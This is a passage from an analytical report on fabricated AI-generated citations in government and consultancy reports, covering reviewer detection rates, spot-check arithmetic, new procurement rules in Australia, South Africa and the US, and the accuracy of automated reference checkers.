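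Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but it is unclear whether checking made them doubtful or they checked because they were already doubtful. Nothing depended on the answers, so an official ought to be more careful. Still, footnotes seem to reassure people mainly by being there, so invented ones can reassure them too.

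Reviewers might catch more errors if they were warned, given more time or held responsible. The 20-hour course in Pakistan was a more thorough warning than most officials will ever get. The evidence on time is mostly self-reported. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, cite several American cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. This suggests they would defer less on reference lists than on diagnoses, because looking up a title is much easier than second-guessing a diagnosis.

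Lawyers are also an informal test of accountability, because they are personally answerable for what they file and judges have fined and reprimanded them with increasing severity. Liu and colleagues still identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. Many more people also now use AI, so the rate per AI-assisted filing could have fallen while the total rose.

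*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people in an experiment became less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. This matters when a drafter asks a chatbot to support a claim that no study supports, because the drafter then needs to be willing to say "I don't know of a source."

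### Readers who look for errors

The results above are for people who were busy with another task, such as making a diagnosis. People who are asked to find errors do better, but they still miss many. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects results from medicine. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4% of the omissions in a text. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught between 42% and 92% of them, or 61.8% on average. Two physicians judging whether clinical notes contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time.

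Omissions are a different fault from invented references, but in both cases the evidence of the fault isn't on the page. A reader can study the citation of the Centrelink book in Deloitte's footnotes closely and see nothing wrong with it.

Reviewers can disagree even when they check citations directly. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers independently sorted 157 citation records into five classes, including "verifiable" and "fabricated", and agreed on 80.9% before discussing the rest. Some of the disagreements were probably about vague mentions of guidelines rather than whether an article existed, so a simple existence check should have a lower error rate. Australian officials made similar errors when they checked Deloitte's report.

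Editors do sometimes catch fake references. Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of them. She uses plagiarism software to flag references that match published ones only partly or in unusual ways. Ordinary peer review may also filter out some of these papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) compared submissions to computational linguistics conferences with the papers accepted, and found that review removed papers with suspected invented references "to some extent". Reviewers may have rejected these papers without noticing the references, since a paper with a careless bibliography may also contain careless research.

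Software finds more errors than most people do, but it also raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs, added some false case summaries written by models, and had GPT-5 look for the errors using search tools. It caught 84.4% of them, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. It was worst at wrong page numbers, catching 52.8%. Someone has to check those warnings, and may check less carefully after dismissing several false ones.

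### A second and a third reviewer

Most official reports pass through many hands, so each person might miss a good deal without much harm. If every reviewer independently has a chance p of catching a false reference, then r reviewers together catch it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^r

Three reviewers who each catch half of the false references would together catch 87.5%, but three who each catch 5% would together catch only 14%. Adding reviewers therefore helps little unless they look at the sources.

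In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because their misses only partly overlapped. The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when the systems' results are combined.

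Unlike AI reviewers, people might check a paper less carefully when they know a colleague will read it next. Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer working alone would catch 50% of false references. If adding a second reviewer makes both less careful, the pair will catch fewer than the one did alone if each catches less than about 29%. Testing this would mean telling some reviewers that a colleague will check the references after them, telling others that nobody will, and comparing what they find. Neither Litvak nor *GhostCite*, the study of citations at computing conferences, did that.

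The survey in *GhostCite* suggests that reviewers think checking references is someone else's job. Of 94 researchers, 91.5% held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations and 3.2% held reviewers responsible. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. If the other 23.3% really do check every reference, a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers has a 55% chance of getting at least one who does. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and it is based on only seven reviewers who may check thoroughly.

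*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* examines 100 fabricated citations that each got past three to five expert reviewers. Reviewers at elite conferences concentrate on method, novelty and results. The sample includes only citations that got through, so it can't show how many the reviewers caught. Fabricated citations are also getting into more biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that found a nonexistent source in one of every 2,828 papers published in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

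Government reviewers outnumber a journal's, but they are more alike in what they ignore. Litvak's systems did well together because they missed different things. Five clusters of South African directors-general all read for conflicts with their own programmes, so they miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of a spot check

A reviewer with an hour to spare might look up a random selection of references. Let N be the number of references, k the number that are invented and n the number checked. The probability of finding at least one invented reference is

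P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the whole selection is sound. For the MAHA report, with 7 invented references among 522, the first reference checked is sound with probability 515/522, the next with probability 514/521, and so on. Multiplying 20 such fractions gives 0.76, so a check of 20 finds something 24% of the time. South Africa's draft had 6 among 67, and there the same 20 checks succeed 89% of the time.

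| References checked | MAHA report (7 of 522) | South Africa's draft (6 of 67) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 64% |
| 20 | 24% | 89% |
| 50 | 51% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 78% | – |
| 146 | 90% | – |

Reaching 90% takes 146 checks in the first case and 21 in the second.

The formula assumes that every check is perfect and that references are chosen at random. If a checker recognises only 80% of the invented references they look up, checking 20 references in the MAHA report gives about a 20% chance of catching at least one, and checking 146 gives about an 83% chance. People tend to start at the beginning, but the four invented articles NOTUS named were all in later chapters.

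A check that finds no false references is also weaker evidence than it seems. If one reference in seven on a long list is false, a random 20 will still all be sound about 5% of the time, so 20 sound references are good evidence only against a high share of false ones. A single false reference is the hardest to catch, since checking 10 of 40 references finds it only a quarter of the time. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the affected papers in the biomedical audit had just one or two.

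A spot check can reveal that a reference list contains invented entries, but it is unlikely to find them all. For a 90% chance of finding all seven invented references in the MAHA report, a checker would have to look up 515 of the 522.

### How long a full check takes

Checking that a reference exists is usually quick, because the title comes up on the first search. It takes longer when that search fails. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* searched Google Scholar first, then tried the author list and the full title. It repeated this in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, and finally checked the journal issue and the publisher's site before calling a reference fabricated.

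Suppose that nine references in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 20, and that a support check takes half an hour. These times are assumptions, but they give a sense of scale:

| Document | References | Full existence check | Full support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | 522 | About 41 hours | About 260 hours |
| South Africa's draft | 67 | About 5 hours | About 34 hours |

Two real efforts give a rough test of these figures. NOTUS spent five days checking the MAHA footnotes. If both reporters worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, they spent 80 hours, or about nine minutes per footnote, including the time spent checking whether some of the sources supported the claims citing them. For *GhostCite*, 16 researchers took about a month to check 2,530 citations, or about an hour per citation if they worked full-time. But these were the difficult cases that software had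 failed to match, and independent reviewers double-checked every one.

An existence check of the MAHA report would thus have taken one person about a week, out of the 100 days the commission had. Software can do the first pass in minutes, since one tool checks ten references in about two seconds, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. The support check would have taken one person six or seven weeks, but only it would have caught the review that was cited on psychotherapy, a treatment the review never covered.

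### From the laboratory to a sign-off

Nearly everyone in these experiments had a question to answer and the material needed to answer it. The doctors in Pakistan had the patient's history, and the radiologists had the mammogram. A partner or minister who signs off a report is deciding whether to stand behind its conclusions, and isn't given the cited works. Detection rates of 45% or 60% come from people who were examining the relevant evidence. Someone who never looks at it will catch almost no errors, even without any psychological bias.

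Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in the MAHA report. Doctors in the flawed group saw wrong recommendations in half their cases, and the radiologists saw them in 12 of their last 40. About one in 75 of the MAHA report's footnotes was invented, so a reader would have gone through long stretches of sound references, which gave them good reason to stop checking.

In other ways, reviewers should catch more errors in a real sign-off than in an experiment. Reputations depend on it, the reviewers have days instead of minutes, and they can ask the drafter where a source came from. Several people can also share the work, if someone divides it up.

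Australia's employment department accidentally came close to running the missing experiment, a comparison of reviewers given different instructions. The official who read Deloitte's draft sent back a list of formatting problems, while the people who later checked the references one by one found most of the invented ones. The later reviewers had a different instruction, knew that some references were false, and may have had more time, but they had no special software or training.

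## The rules adopted afterwards, tested against the cases

A new rule would help most if it assigned someone to look up the references before publication. Australian officials looked them up afterwards, and few of the rules adopted since 2025 require anyone to do it earlier. Most deal with disclosure of AI use or responsibility for the result. Governments have also used financial penalties, and one EU agency now requires a check of the references.

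### New contract terms and promises

Australia has the most detailed rules. Its federal departments must buy nearly all their consultancy advice through a panel of approved firms, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026). The Department of Finance runs the panel and added sections on AI to its forms in December 2025. Where a department allows AI, bidders must state whether they will use it. The bidding form, *Schedule 5* (2025), has spaces for each system's name and purpose, how much it will be used, how government data will be handled and what safeguards will apply. Departments can count risky AI use against a bid.

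The contract wording is in the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025). A firm may use AI only as the department has approved, and is "fully responsible" for the work regardless. It "must conduct quality assurance checks" on AI output, keep detailed records of its AI use and hand them over on request. A department can instead choose a clause that bans AI from the work. Neither version mentions citations.

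These terms bind a firm once it signs an order that contains them. A note on the order form makes the template optional, but the Department of Finance advised departments to use the new forms from then on. The government already had model AI clauses for its contracts, but those were optional, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. Buyers also had to tailor them to each contract, as the government's lawyers explained in AGS's *Legal update no327*. In May 2026 Finance was still adding AI clauses to its standard contracts for other purchases, according to its briefing *APS AI Plan* (2026).

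The Department of Finance is more lenient with its own staff. Its guidance, which IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* dates to March and April 2026, exempts "routine drafting or summarising" from disclosure if someone reviews and approves the final content. An official who had ChatGPT complete a reference list could reasonably call that routine drafting, and the reviewer might never know ChatGPT was used.

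South Africa's communications department promised in May 2026 to formalise its expectations on disclosure, validation and accountability. Moonstone reported that the department was also working with the National School of Government on guidance for other departments. None of this was yet in force. Earlier that month, the law firm DLA Piper noted in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the country had no specific AI policy or regulation.

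In the United States, the nearest thing to a new rule is a contract clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) responded to the first draft, issued in March 2026, by advising contractors to take stock of their direct and indirect AI use. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the revised draft of 17 June as being about protecting government data that contractors process with language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also covers bias and subcontractors, and that GSA took comments until 3 August. Protecting government data would not prevent a contractor from delivering a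 report with invented references.

| Body | Rule | Date | Binding? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Department of Finance | Consultants declare their AI uses and keep to the approved ones | December 2025 | Yes, in a signed order | Disclosure |
| Australia's Department of Finance | Consultants are fully responsible and must check AI output | December 2025 | Yes, in a signed order | Responsibility |
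| ENISA | A person verifies the references in every public report | April 2026 | On ENISA's own staff | Checking |
| South Africa's communications department | Rules on disclosure, validation and accountability | Promised in May 2026 | No | Disclosure and responsibility |
| US General Services Administration | Contractors protect data in language models | Revised in June 2026 | No, a proposal | None of the four |

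None of these rules sets a new financial penalty for false references. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the premier's office asked for new AI guidelines after the second case there. Deloitte and KPMG mostly pointed to their existing rules on review and human oversight.

### Disclosure of one use and not another

Australia's employment department had approved Deloitte's use of AI to analyse computer code, but the false references came from its staff also using AI on the citations. Under the new terms, this would be a breach of contract unless Deloitte had listed it. The breach would strengthen a claim for a refund, but the department would probably not have known about it in time, because a firm describes its AI use when it bids and Deloitte's staff used AI on the citations just before they issued the report.

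If Deloitte had listed "formatting citations", the department would probably have approved it, because the task sounds harmless. Disclosure would have helped only if an official knew that a model can change a list while formatting it, and then looked up the entries.

A later Deloitte report is the closest thing to a real test. Western Australia paid the firm A$166,000 to study merging three universities in Perth. Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread, according to Stanciuc. The first two tasks are among the most likely to produce false references, and critics found some in the study in October 2026, starting with a post on Reddit. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reports that the government ordered corrections only after these "internet sleuths" had identified the errors. The disclosure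 may have made readers more suspicious, but it didn't lead anyone to fix the references before publication.

Disclosure is more useful once someone has found a fault. Records like those Australia now requires could show what a drafter asked a model to do. The letters between Deloitte and the government don't include this. But by default, consultants don't have to hand over the internal working papers that law or professional standards require them to keep, and a firm might argue that its source list is one of these.

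South Africa's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, wants to go beyond self-disclosure and introduce "verification and authentication mechanisms". If that means software that detects AI-written text, it would not solve the problem, because such detectors do not check whether references exist (Badalova and Mayr, 2026, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*).

### Drafters and approvers

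The Australian clause on full responsibility stops a firm from blaming its software, but Deloitte was already responsible for its report. The order form has a space for the names of key staff, but not for the name of the person who vouches for the sources. Naming that person could have helped in Tromsø, where nobody was responsible for answering the margin comment about the sources.

South Africa suspended two drafters but none of the people who approved the policy. The directors-general and ministers have no new reason to look up references, and a different drafter could make the same mistake. Suspensions may make drafters more careful and more willing to disclose AI use at the start, but they also give an official who has already used ChatGPT without disclosing it a strong reason to stay quiet.

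If approvers had to sign a statement that somebody had checked every reference, they would at least need to ask who had checked them. The signature could become a formality, as other sign-offs have, but a false statement would be easier to prove than a vague failure of oversight.

Australian agencies had appointed 42 chief AI officers by 22 May 2026, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI rather than to catch invented references. A new review committee will give non-binding advice on high-risk uses, which few people would take to include bibliographies.

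### Whether a refund changes incentives

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about a fifth of its fee and far more than a check of the references would have cost. The Final Report had roughly 140 references. At just under five minutes each, the average assumed for the MAHA report, looking them all up would take about 11 hours and cost A$3,300 at an assumed A$300 an hour. The check would therefore pay for itself if skipping it carried more than about a 3% chance of such a refund, even ignoring the damage to the firm's reputation.

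On these figures, a larger refund would give the firm little more reason to check. The firm pays the refund, but a consultant with a deadline the next day may decide whether to skip the check. The firm may also have thought, with some justification, that discovery was very unlikely, since it depended on a welfare academic who happened to know the supposed author.

Western Australia is also seeking a refund from Deloitte, but its case doesn't show whether repaying the federal government changed Deloitte's behaviour. The study's web address includes "final report 2025", so Deloitte may have written the study before that repayment.

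Withholding money could work better than asking for it back. Finance's user guide recommends that departments tie payments to milestones. A department could make the last payment depend on a completed reference check, which would give the firm a reason to find errors before publication. Neither the bidding form nor the order form includes such a condition.

Losing future work would hurt a consultancy more than refunding a fee. Under the government's supplier code, a firm that behaves unethically may be excluded from a tender, face corrective measures or have its contract cancelled, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). But financial penalties only work on contractors. Public employees wrote South Africa's AI policy, Tromsø's school plan and the Birmingham police report, so there was no fee to reclaim.

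### An automated reference check, step by step

Software can do most of an existence check. The invented asthma article in the MAHA report, credited to Harold Farber and three co-authors, shows how:

1. **Extract.** The program splits each reference into authors, title, journal, year and any DOI. This often goes wrong with PDFs. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) took references from the authors' original files where it could, for 60.9% of submissions. A government office has its own draft and can do the same.
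2. **Search.** The program looks for the title and authors in databases of publications such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. For the asthma reference, it would probably find Farber's real article from the same year.
3. **Compare.** The first author, journal and year match, but the title and co-authors don't. *HalluCitation Matters* counts a reference as hallucinated if no such work turns up, or if a similar work differs in at least two key details, so this reference fails. Deloitte's reference to Terry Carney's article had only a wrong title and would count as an ordinary error, but a checker should still flag it.
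4. **Pass mismatches to a person.** In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, 239 of 904 candidate references had no matching title. The researchers removed those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched databases, publishers' pages and the web for the rest.

The last step matters because many real works are missing from the databases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its pre-chatbot level, without classifying individual references.

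### How accurate the checkers are

Badalova and Mayr ran five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found 33 faulty. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
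| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The best checkers missed very few faulty references but also flagged about half of the sound ones. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document, so the ranking could easily change.

Even a checker with this many false alarms would be useful. If RefChecker did equally well on the MAHA report, it would flag about 268 of the 522 footnotes. It would have an 81% chance of catching all seven invented references, assuming that it misses references independently of each other. Someone who looked up 268 footnotes at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding all seven. A reviewer would still have to check about 261 false alarms.

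Other studies report higher accuracy. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that a checker called CiteTracer detected 99.0% of hallucinated references on average across types, compared with 93.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 wrongly called only 50 of 1,015 real references hallucinated, about 5%. CiteTracer's developers built the benchmark used for these tests, and it may be tidier than a real document. GPT-5.5 did badly on ambiguous references, calling 152 of 245 hallucinated, and reports like KPMG's contain many references of this kind.

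*Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested another checker on the 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS that had got past expert reviewers. The checker flagged 94, mostly because the listed authors did not match any real paper with that title. The test included no genuine references, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* rechecked 75 citations that the software had classed as hallucinated and found that 8 were real. A department that deleted every flagged reference would therefore lose some genuine sources.

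### Faults outside the databases

A check against publication databases would have had mixed results on the known cases:

| Fault or source | Known case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Deloitte's book on Centrelink | Flagged |
| Misattributed reference | Carney's article under a wrong title | Usually flagged |
| Unsupporting reference | A review of therapy for adults, cited for children | Missed |
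| Invented quotation | The words of "Justice Davis" | Missed |
| Legal source | Sections 42UC to 42UO of a social security Act | Needs a database of legislation |
| Unpublished source | Internal files that Deloitte cited by number | Needs access to the file |

The check suits South Africa's draft policy well, because the false references that News24 printed all imitate journal articles. It also suits the invented articles in the MAHA report and Newfoundland's health plan. It would be much less useful for KPMG's study, which mostly cites web pages, and for ENISA's footnotes, where a simple link test would work better.

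Official reports often cite laws, internal files and government web pages, which scholarly databases rarely include. If the software flags every reference it can't find, reviewers will have to work through long lists of real documents, but if it skips these sources, it will miss a "departmental analysis" that a drafter invented. An office would need to sort these sources into a separate list and have someone open each one.

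### Enforcement, bans and better software

One view is that existing duties are enough if someone enforces them. Deloitte already had to deliver work of professional quality before anyone wrote an AI clause, and the department used that duty to recover part of the fee. The American judge who blocked the policy on "body literacy" also relied on long-standing law. DLA Piper argues that South Africa should use its existing laws where possible, and calls verification of AI output "a baseline requirement of good governance".

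But these duties took effect only after an outsider had found the fault, and even then enforcement has been patchy. Brake reported that Newfoundland's professional body for accountants decided it could not investigate Deloitte over its use of AI. Australia's standard contracts have required suppliers to report "significant events" since 2023, but Deloitte argued that its false references did not count as one. Existing duties are a reasonable basis for penalties, but a general duty of care doesn't specify who on a busy team should look up the references.

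Others would bar drafters from using AI to find sources. A ban makes most sense when the claim already exists and the drafter asks a model to support it, as in Tromsø and apparently in Newfoundland's health plan. If no such source exists, a drafter who has to search a library database will notice. Banning AI only for sourcing would add far less time and expense than excluding it altogether, which Finance warns departments "could increase the delivery time and project costs".

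A complete ban on AI would be hard to enforce, since the police staff in Birmingham used Copilot without authorisation and the South African officials did not disclose ChatGPT. Deloitte's staff might also have thought that a ban didn't apply to them, because they saw their task as formatting. A ban that used Australia's contract definition of AI would probably also rule out RefChecker, which uses a language model to investigate suspicious references. That definition covers any system that infers from its input how to produce content or recommendations.

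Better models and checkers may well eliminate invented references. The best research agents already invent none in some tests, and a checker built into a word processor could flag most of any that remain. But offices don't always use the best tools. Deloitte's platform still included GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2025, and ENISA published its dead links even though link-testing software had existed for decades.

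The remaining errors may also be harder to find. The six citations that got past the checker in *Hallucination Detector* each resembled a real paper in both title and authors, and a better model's mistakes are likely to be more like these. Better search does little to ensure that a source supports the claim it is cited for. A reference checker would also miss errors that don't involve sources. In the Western Australian study, according to Guardian Australia, two costs that add up to A$659 million were given a total of A$399 million.
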